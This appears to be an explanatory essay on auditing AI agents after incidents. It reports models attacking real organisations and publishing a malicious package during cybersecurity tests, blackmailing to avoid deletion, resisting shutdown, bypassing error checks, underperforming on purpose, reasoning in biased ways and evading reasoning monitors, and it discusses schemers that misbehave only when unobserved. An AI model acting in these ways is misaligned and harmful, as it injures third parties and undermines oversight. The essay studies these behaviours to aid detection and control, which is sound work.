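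The investigator then finds a change to the situation for which the explanations predict different behavior, and runs the changed situation many times. In the migration example, three changes would distinguish between a false belief about the risk, a misplaced decimal point and the pursuit of a speed score.

| Change to the replay | False belief | Poor reasoning | Bad intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the 10% risk in the instructions | Switches to slow | Stays with fast | Stays with fast |
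| Also supply the expected outage cost of $500 | Switches to slow | Switches to slow | Stays with fast |
| Leave out the speed score | Stays with fast | Stays with fast | Switches to slow |

No two columns are the same, so the three sets of replays together point to one explanation. Real agents fit the columns less neatly. For example, an agent may hold a false belief because it is scored on speed, and may then explain away the 10% figure when it sees it. This was the central problem in the real incidents of 2026.

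Since nobody can look up a model's true motive, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues rely on several independent experiments that support the same conclusion. They give a lot of weight to a specific prediction that comes true and much less to one that fails, because the experiment may be flawed. For example, the investigator may have removed the speed score from the instructions but left it in a ticket that the agent also reads. Removing the score may also make the job look less urgent, so the experiment changes two things at once. Another cause may also mask the effect of the one being tested.

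In an earlier study, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz asked the open model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to a company's investors. The company's documents included a legal review revealing that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model raised the problem in the email in 65% of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced the review with a mundane one.

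Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Only removing several reasons together brought the rate close to zero, at about 3%. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it had an effect once other reasons were removed. An investigator who tested that change alone would have wrongly ruled out the client's location as a reason.

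Kimi K2.5 also disclosed the problem at different rates depending on the recipient: in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If ethics alone had driven disclosure, the regulator should have been told at least as often as the board, so the recipient's financial stake probably played a part. Kimi K2.5's own explanations would not have settled this, because it endorsed many motives at once and the one it cited most did not have the largest effect.

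### The model that didn't want to fix the errors

*Model Incrimination* applies the procedure to six environments in which models do something suspicious for unclear reasons. In the best-described case, the one from the substitution test, Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed an error check in 13% of runs instead of dealing with a code library's old errors. The model's third-person answers had already made a misunderstanding unlikely.

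The model's reasoning suggested laziness, with remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", though it also claimed that its own approach was more proper than the user's. If laziness was the cause, fewer errors should lead to fewer workarounds, and the rate of workarounds did fall steadily as the researchers reduced the number of errors. A model that had misread the instructions would have had no obvious reason to respond to the amount of work.

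They then asked whether Kimi K2 Thinking knew that the user would disapprove. An agent that knows it has done something wrong might try to hide it, so they let the model choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the work properly.

This is weaker evidence than the finding about laziness, and the researchers say they could easily be wrong. The model may have recognised the test, found the choice confusing or had some other reason not to cover up. People also break rules openly, as when a driver knowingly parks illegally for five minutes without hiding the car. The test is therefore evidence that the model wasn't secretly working against its user, but it doesn't rule out that the model knowingly ignored an instruction.

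The paper's other cases had various causes. DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test when the documents warned of consequences for scoring too well, often because it read the warning as an instruction to do badly. The researchers also concluded that frontier models cheat on their tasks strategically, while weaker models do not. In the earlier study, R1 deceived people about a sabotaged evaluation because it was trying to stay consistent with past actions the researchers had made it appear to have taken. No other model they studied did this.

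### Shutdown and blackmail

One of the best-known alarming results, which many readers took as evidence of a drive for self-preservation, looks different after this kind of work. Models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even when the instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the instructions made clear that the shutdown did, the models stopped resisting. A system determined to survive would have had more reason to resist after the clarification, because it could no longer expect to be excused.

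In the other case, models threatened with deletion blackmailed a person to prevent it. When Hopman and colleagues removed the one line in the prompt that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had almost no effect on the rate.

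The blackmail result does less to excuse the model than the shutdown result does. Clarifying the instructions eliminated the shutdown resistance, as we would expect if the model had misunderstood them. Removing the line about goals still left blackmail in nearly one run in five, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model thought its principal would welcome blackmail. The prompt made blackmail far more common, so 86% is a bad estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, but this doesn't tell us whether the model knew that blackmail was unwanted.

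### Three break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

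All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where Claude could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other.

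The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke in, took passwords and other credentials, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

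Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Early in the run, it noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

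An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

### Why Anthropic first blamed the test set-up

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It had reasonable grounds. Its own prompt had given the models a false belief about the internet, and realistic-looking targets are normal in such exercises. The models used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model was the one that stopped, though it warned against concluding much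 from three incidents.

Parts of the same account were already evidence against a mistaken belief. Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, so a false belief about the internet can't explain why it carried on. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then had to find an email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Anthropic thought a human participant would have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

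A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to an operational failure and two alignment problems. In September, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) went further and called the models' behaviour misaligned. It named the two problems as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

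### What the replays changed

Much of the evidence for the new assessment came from replays, in which Anthropic restarted the models at different points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw.

| Model | Its conclusion about the target | What it did | What happened in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued | Attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised it |
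| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Continued | Carried on despite clearer evidence, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Simulated, then real | Stopped | Continued the attack in most runs |

In July, the research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging fact in the account. It now looks like luck, because Anthropic found that the model usually kept attacking when restarted. Judging the model's policy by a single run had made it look more careful than it was.

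Opus 4.7 looked worst in July because it knowingly attacked a real company, but the replays suggest it believed the company was a permitted target, since it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. Correcting that belief changed its behaviour. It was still reckless, because it almost never questioned the assumption before attacking, and it also deleted some of the company's records. But the main cause was a mistake about permission, and a clear statement of scope would probably prevent much of the harm.

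Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and if it sincerely believed this, the attack was a mistake. Several results count against a sincere belief. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual outputs from the incident without the rest of the task. Several times, when it saw evidence that it was online, the model remarked that its plan would succeed either way. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

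However, Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence became unambiguous and never tried to conceal what it had done. Anthropic also checked the model's internal activity for signs that it didn't believe its own statements, and found only weak ones.

Mythos 5 understood that the attack would be wrong on the real internet, so whether it acted with bad intent depends on whether it believed it was in a simulation. It may have had serious doubts about this and settled them in the way that let it finish the task. An auditor who has to choose between "mistake" and "bad intent" will lose this information. That choice matters less for finding a fix than the fact that correcting the belief didn't reliably stop the behaviour, which means better documentation would not have been enough.

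### An attack on someone the model called a persona

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident with Mythos 5 in July. It is a useful comparison because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so nobody had told it that the internet was out of reach. During a cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. The model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas".

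In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI with edited evidence. They simulated every outside system so that no real person was at risk. They added as many as 16 clarifications that the project's owner was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

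After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it kept attacking. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs, so the true rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A false belief can't easily explain this, because the model had the same information when it acted as when it answered correctly. But the model may be in a different state during a long task than when it answers a direct question, and the correct judgement may never have come up. There is some support for this. Across the models tested, the share of attacking runs that contained any reasoning about real harm ranged from 11% to 57%. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may work less well during long,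 difficult tasks than in answers to questions. In that case the model would be careless rather than defiant, but just as dangerous to the project's owner.

The researchers also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the owner was real. It often gave reasons that were not evidence. In 90% of its answers, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the owner must be part of it. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the owner was simulated.

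This resembles the test of whether an agent's errors favour its own score. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain these errors, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. But the one-sidedness is somewhat less striking than it looks, because the owner was real and a bad argument for that conclusion would have been easier for the researchers to overlook. Matching cases with simulated owners would show whether Mythos 5 also argues badly that an owner is real.

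### Models that stopped for the wrong reason

AISI then built 100 simulated exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. In each, the model had a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it, and could attack an unrelated third party instead.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to a third party | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
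| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult. It might well attack if the obstacles were smaller. A principal who saw only the scores would trust both models equally. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, since most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text.

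### The agents that knew

The attack on Hugging Face is a clearer case of knowing violation. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk investigated it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

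These agents acknowledged in their own reasoning that the attack was out of scope, so an investigator doesn't have to ask what would have happened if they had understood the rules. According to METR and Redwood, the agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. They resemble the agent in case three of the migration example, which knew its principal would object and went ahead for the sake of a score. Their case also shows that bad intent doesn't require hostility towards anyone.

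Mythos 5 never made such an admission, and so new monitors that Anthropic tested missed its incident. These monitors read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents, but in the Mythos 5 case they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. If auditors require an admission as proof, they will clear a model that first convinces itself it is innocent. Software that blocks dangerous actions while the model is running did catch the behaviour reliably.

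### What to presume when the evidence is thin

Most principals can't run hundreds of replays after every incident, so their default assumption often decides the verdict. *Scheming in the Wild* (2026) presumes mundane error. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a good argument for doubting sinister explanations. It lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that had more innocent explanations, including the shutdown and blackmail results, and warns that repeated sensational claims make people less likely to believe a true one.

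Those ten cases are a poor guide to how often real incidents are innocent. Most came from artificial tests, some with prompts that pushed the model towards drastic action, and people chose them because they had a benign explanation. The essay also predicts that a competent misaligned model will act where it can plausibly claim a mistake. The evidence there is about equally likely whether the model was mistaken or knowingly broke a rule, so an investigator who starts by presuming error will still presume it at the end.

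It helps to separate the verdict from the response. After one outage in the migration example, the auditor put the chance of bad intent at 14.3%, with an honest mistake more likely. Suppose that isolating the agent and monitoring it closely would cost $2,000. If it is acting with bad intent and nobody restrains it, it will lose the principal an average of $300 at each of the next 50 migrations, or $15,000. The controls are worth buying if

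chance of bad intent × $15,000 > $2,000,

which means any chance above 13.3%. The principal should therefore pay for them, even though the agent is probably innocent. For an honest mistake, putting the 10% figure in the instructions costs almost nothing, so the principal can do that as well.

The threshold falls quickly as the possible loss grows. If the agent could do $1 million of damage, the same controls would be worth buying at a 0.2% chance of bad intent. Wrongly suspecting an AI system can also cause delays, waste work and lead the principal to replace a good system with a worse one. But a principal can usually remove extra monitoring after a few months, while the harm from clearing a guilty system may be permanent.

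An auditor can reasonably presume error when wording a report, since accusing a system of bad intent ought to require strong evidence. But that presumption is a bad rule for deciding what access the system keeps. If the auditor can't tell from the replays which explanation is right, they can write "unresolved" with an estimated probability, and the principal can act on that probability.

The principal can also make future incidents easier to judge by stating boundaries as instructions instead of factual claims. Anthropic now advises its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the claim turns out to be false, a model that notices has to infer whether the principal wants it to stay offline. An instruction removes that guesswork, so investigators have less to dispute if the model breaks it.

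### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently in a replay if it notices that it is being tested. Singh and Kroiz distinguish between a model that thinks its surroundings are artificial and one that has worked out which behaviour the researchers are measuring. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would outside the test, while one that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual.

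AISI found both problems. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% rate of attempted attacks may overestimate the rate in real exercises. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Their lower attack rates could come from better alignment or from better recognition of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which.

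Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own reconstruction of the PyPI incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked less often than Mythos 5, and they attacked only after they wrote that they were in a simulation, which was true here. This statement is a weak excuse, since Mythos 5 had written the same thing on the real internet. AISI recommends treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

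### Depending on the model's own words

A model's answers to direct questions can mislead, as can its written reasoning. AISI asked seven models whether an attack would harm a real person, and six frequently attacked in situations where they had said it would. When AISI asked only whether the project's owner was real, just three models, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. An investigator should therefore choose the questions before seeing any answers, and word each one in several ways.

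Auditors can check how far to trust the whole procedure by testing it on cases with a known answer. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues tried this with a task in which an agent had to pay back a friend. One model secretly had the additional goal of sending money to an address one letter away from the friend's. They altered what another model saw so that it sent money to the same wrong address in good faith. The actions are identical, so a sound investigation should find a knowing violation only in the first model. They describe this version as a rough experiment, but an auditor could use the same idea to measure how often investigators mistake an honest error for a knowing violation, or the reverse.

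### Developers who judge their own models

Anthropic trained Claude, ran the tests and wrote the first verdict. That verdict was the one most favourable to the model, and Anthropic reversed much of it within two months. It had published quickly so that others would know about the incidents, and it disclosed the evidence against its earlier account, including a transcript of the PyPI attack. But a company that sells a model has an interest in blaming the test instead of the model, and outsiders can rarely check its conclusion because only the developer has the model's full reasoning and the means to run replays.

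AISI's investigation is more independent, though not completely. Its staff worked closely with Anthropic and used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify every model's behaviour, including Opus 5's own.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial period of eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of runs that its July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

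## Why a clean record says little about rare catastrophes

A principal who has investigated every incident in an agent's record still has to decide how much to infer from the decisions that passed without incident. A thousand decisions without a disaster are evidence that disasters are infrequent. But if one disaster would cost a billion dollars, the principal needs to know that disasters are far rarer than a thousand decisions could show.

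### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same small chance *p* of failing at each decision, and the decisions are independent. The probability of *n* decisions in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

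*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if no migration has caused an outage, the 95% upper bound on the outage rate is about three divided by the number of migrations. The bound is 4% after 75 migrations and 1% after 300. The true rate could be far lower. The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below it, because that chance also depends on what the auditor believed before seeing the record.

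The best-known use of this calculation concerns self-driving cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

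without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years, according to a passage from the report that Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quoted to a mailing list of safety engineers. Some other comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

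No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time. Polizeros' *test driving autonomous vehicles for safety is not practical* (2016) reports that Paddock said even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. After 10 million miles without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is still 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the benchmark.

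Fleets have since driven much further. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced in 2025 that its cars had passed 100 million miles without a human driver. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the upper bound would be 3 deaths per 100 million miles, still almost three times the benchmark. The calculation also treats all the miles as driven by the same software, although developers update it frequently.

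### How the stakes change the number

An acceptable failure rate depends on what a failure costs. Suppose each decision gains the principal *g*, and each also has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that costs *L*. The policy is worth having if the gain exceeds the average loss:

*g* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *g* ÷ *L*.

After *n* clean decisions, the auditor can claim only that *p* is below 3 ÷ *n*. The record therefore shows that the policy is worth having when 3 ÷ *n* is below *g* ÷ *L*, which means

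*n* > 3 × *L* ÷ *g*.

In the migration example, the fast method gains $200 and an outage costs $5,000, so 75 clean migrations are enough. Now suppose the company is a bank, and the fast method could, very rarely, destroy its customers' accounts at a cost of $1 billion. The auditor would need

3 × $1,000,000,000 ÷ $200 = 15 million

clean migrations. At 20 a month, they would take 62,500 years.

Those 15 million migrations would save $3 billion in total, three times the cost of the catastrophe. This ratio holds for any *g* and *L*, so the record is long enough only when the policy has earned three times what the catastrophe would cost. A thousand banks using the same agent could make that many decisions in about 63 years, but all of them would run the risk in the meantime, and their decisions would not be independent.

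The formula also treats a loss of $1 billion as five million times as bad as a loss of $200. If the larger loss would bankrupt the principal or kill people, *L* should be higher than the direct cost, and the number of decisions needed rises in proportion.

### What it costs to wait for the event

A principal could instead keep the fast method until the first catastrophe and then ban it. Waiting for failures is a reasonable way to learn about ordinary outages, because Wald's test needs at least two outages to flag an agent and most companies can afford two losses of $5,000.

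With a rare catastrophe, the first one takes an average of 1 ÷ *p* decisions to arrive, and each of those decisions carries an average loss of *p* × *L*. The average cost of finding out is therefore

(1 ÷ *p*) × (*p* × *L*) = *L*,

or one catastrophe, however rare it is. The rarity affects only how much the policy earns first. In the bank's case, the fast method breaks even at a risk of 1 in 5 million, so it is a bad policy at every risk in this table.

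| Chance of catastrophe per migration | Average number of migrations until the first | Average savings by then | Average net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | $20 million | $980 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | $200 million | $800 million |
| 1 in 4 million | 4 million | $800 million | $200 million |

Most principals would never find out that the fast method wasn't worth the risk. If a bank retires its agent after 10,000 migrations, each with a 1 in a million risk of catastrophe, there is a 99% chance that nothing will have gone wrong. The bank will then remember the fast method as a success that saved $2 million, although its expected result was a net loss of $8 million.

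### What to expect after a long run without failure

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate, but a principal may also want a forecast. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini worked out how long to expect a program to keep running if it has not failed yet. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement for some safety-critical systems to have less than a one-in-a-billion probability of failure per hour prompted the paper.

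Let λ be the program's failure rate per hour, so that its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is *e*^(−λ*t*). Someone with no prior knowledge might treat every value of λ as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule makes high failure rates less plausible, in proportion to *e*^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging over all the rates that remain plausible gives

chance of surviving another *t* hours = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

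A program that has run without failing has even odds of running for the same length of time again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, a 10% chance of running for another 9,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. To have even odds that a program will last a billion hours, a tester would first need to run it for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

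Littlewood and Strigini defend this requirement, though it may sound absurd. Even if an aircraft system fails catastrophically only once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft contains many systems, so the overall chance of a catastrophic failure is higher.

They admit that assuming prior ignorance is unrealistic. But conventional statistics, which uses no prior beliefs, generally gives answers within a factor of ten of theirs unless the tester starts with very strong beliefs.

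### What stronger prior evidence changes

A strong and justified prior belief can support a much better forecast, but then a short test adds hardly anything to it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. In one version where the tester reaches that goal, they already give the program a 45.8% chance before the test, and 1,000 hours without failure raise it to 50%.

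One possible source is the supplier's history. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the tester started with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

After ten successes, the formula gives an 11 ÷ 12 chance that the next product will succeed, which leaves about an 8% chance that it will fall short. The formula also assumes that the next product is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The same difficulty arises when a developer uses the good record of one AI model as evidence about its more capable successor.

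Repairing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns, because the common faults show up early and the rare ones stay hidden. After the 40th repair to one command and control system, testers had run the program for about 22 times its average time between failures at that point. By the 130th repair, the multiple was 70. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long run.

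Mathematical proof offers limited help because it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out whatever causes the failure. Engineers can test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry, because a structure that survives heavy loads will normally survive lighter ones. Software has no comparable test, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of events, and surviving a difficult combination doesn't show that it will survive an ordinary one.

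Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining these sources would give somewhat more confidence, but nowhere near enough for the strictest requirements. Records from many copies in use have shown that some complex products were extremely reliable, but only after the fact. Even those records have limits. The Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

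The problem is at least as hard for AI agents, because a language model has no design document that specifies its behaviour in every situation. This leaves less to prove or inspect.

### How an unskilled manager can look skilled

In the cases so far, the risk was hidden by accident, but an agent can also earn its good record by taking the risk. Foster and Young (2007) show in *The Hedge Fund Game* how this works for fund managers, whose investors often see the returns but not the trades.

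A manager with no skill wants to beat the market by 4% a year. The fund has $100 million, invested in ordinary assets such as government bonds. The manager sells options that work like insurance, paying out a total of $104 million if an unlikely event happens, such as a steep fall in share prices. If the event has a 3.8% chance of happening, a fair price for the options is about $4 million. The manager adds this money to the fund, which now holds exactly enough to cover the payout.

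In most years, nothing happens and the fund ends the year 4% ahead. If the event does happen, the buyers of the insurance take everything. The average result is

(0.962 × $104 million) + (0.038 × $0) ≈ $100 million,

before any interest, so the manager has added nothing. But the chance of beating the market by 4% every year for ten years is

1 ÷ 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 0.68.

An unskilled manager can match any series of excess returns with a probability of at least 1 divided by the total growth factor of those returns. For example, the manager can match a 10% annual excess return for ten years with a probability of about 0.39.

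Suppose an investor thinks that one manager in ten is skilled enough to earn the 4% every year, and that the rest are selling insurance. A skilled manager is only 1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.5 times as likely as an insurance seller to have ten perfect years. After seeing such a record, the investor should raise the estimated chance that the manager is skilled from 10% to about 14%.

An unskilled fund manager can earn a lot by passing as a skilled one. In one of Foster and Young's examples, a fund starts with $100 million and charges fees of 2% of its value and 20% of its gains above the bond rate. A skilled manager who beats a 5% bond by 10% a year earns over $80 million in ten years, while an unskilled imitator earns more than $40 million on average.

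Postponing the bonus until the end doesn't solve the problem, because the fund's growth in the good cases exactly offsets the chance of a collapse. Making managers invest their own money in the fund doesn't screen out the imitators either. A penalty for losses large enough to deter them would also leave skilled managers better off staying away and investing the deposit themselves. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from imitators, so investors need to see how the managers earned their returns.

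There is evidence that this happens in practice. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* quotes the economist Rajan, who described untalented managers as creating "fake alpha" ("alpha" is the excess return credited to skill). Foster and Young also cite a finding by Agarwal and Naik (2004) that the returns of many share-trading hedge funds resemble those of someone selling insurance against a market crash. They add that this doesn't prove the managers are knowingly following such a strategy. The manager's intent hardly matters to investors, because a manager who honestly believes in a lucky strategy will still lose their money.

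The agent in case three of the migration example has a similar strategy. It collects $200 and a better speed score almost every time, and its principal occasionally takes a large loss. If the agent can choose which risks to take, it can favor rarer and larger ones, which makes its record look better while the average loss stays the same. An auditor who reads even a few of its successful decisions is much more likely to notice this than one who counts outages.

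### A system that behaves well until the stakes are high

Foster and Young's imitators run some risk each year, so a long enough record would expose them, but no amount of ordinary work would expose a system that misbehaves only when the stakes are high.

The likelihood ratio shows the difference. If an unsound agent fails with probability *p* at every decision, and a sound one never does, *n* clean decisions have a likelihood ratio in favour of the sound agent of

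1 ÷ (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this reaches 20 after about 3,000 decisions. But suppose the unsound agent acts exactly like the sound one in every case that the auditor observes. Each clean decision is then equally probable under both explanations, and the likelihood ratio is

1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1

for any *n*. An auditor who began with a 5% suspicion should still have a 5% suspicion after 15 million clean decisions.

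Even an agent that isn't scheming can have a clean record before it causes a catastrophe. An agent that misreads every sum above a billion dollars will have a perfect record until someone gives it such a sum. A scheming agent is worse because it chooses when to fail, and might wait until it can do the most damage.

The best reply is that such an agent has to recognise the right moment, and recognise it reliably. If it mistakes a convincing test for a real opportunity 1% of the time, its chance of getting through 300 independent tests is

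0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Passing all of them would then favour the sound agent by a likelihood ratio of about 20, and the auditor's suspicion should fall from 5% to about 0.3%.

The agent can reduce its risk of exposure by acting only when it is almost certain that it isn't being tested. If it mistakes only one test in 100,000 for reality, passing 300 tests is almost no evidence of good intent. But an agent this cautious will miss many real opportunities, unless reality contains some sign that the tests lack. Realistic tests therefore have some value even if they never catch anything, because they make acting on a real opportunity riskier. They lose this value if the agent learns to wait for a sign that no tester can fake.

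Current models do not reliably distinguish tests from reality, though the evidence is patchy. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra usually noticed that its results were fabricated, while Mythos 5 rarely mentioned a possible test and had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. An agent waiting for a real opportunity to misbehave would expose itself if it mistook a test for reality. If it instead mistook reality for a test, it would behave well and miss a real opportunity.

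A high rate of correct suspicion doesn't show that a model can tell tests from real work, because a model that called everything a test would be right in every test. The auditor would have to know how often the model suspects a test during real work, and a model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, so the reply may weaken over time.

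OpenAI has proposed that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds that would block further progress, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. This is sensible, but it protects the principal only if the developer can detect that a model has recognised a test even when the model doesn't reveal it.

### Near misses and other precursors

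Instead of waiting for a catastrophe, one can count the more frequent events that come before it. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a response to the RAND report. Crashes are far more common than deaths, and by his reading of RAND's graph, a fleet would need only about 1 million miles to show that it crashes no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

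A precursor, such as a crash, is informative about a catastrophe only if it leads to the catastrophe about as often as before. Bishop argues that seat belts and airbags will protect people in driverless cars as well, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. But a driverless car could avoid many minor collisions and still fail to brake in the few that kill people.

An auditor can sometimes measure both steps. Suppose a bank loses its accounts only if the agent wrongly deletes the database and the backup then fails. With 3,000 decisions and no wrongful deletion, the first risk is below 1 in 1,000. With 3,000 practice restores and no failure, so is the second. If the two are independent, the chance of losing the accounts is below

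1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1 million.

The auditor would have reached this bound with 6,000 observations instead of 3 million, but the confidence would fall slightly, to about 90%, because either bound could be wrong.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Engineers once hoped to make software highly reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which this helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar errors, and inputs that were difficult for one version tended to be difficult for the others. Similarly, an agent confused enough to delete the wrong database might also delete its backup, and an agent acting deliberately certainly could if it had access.

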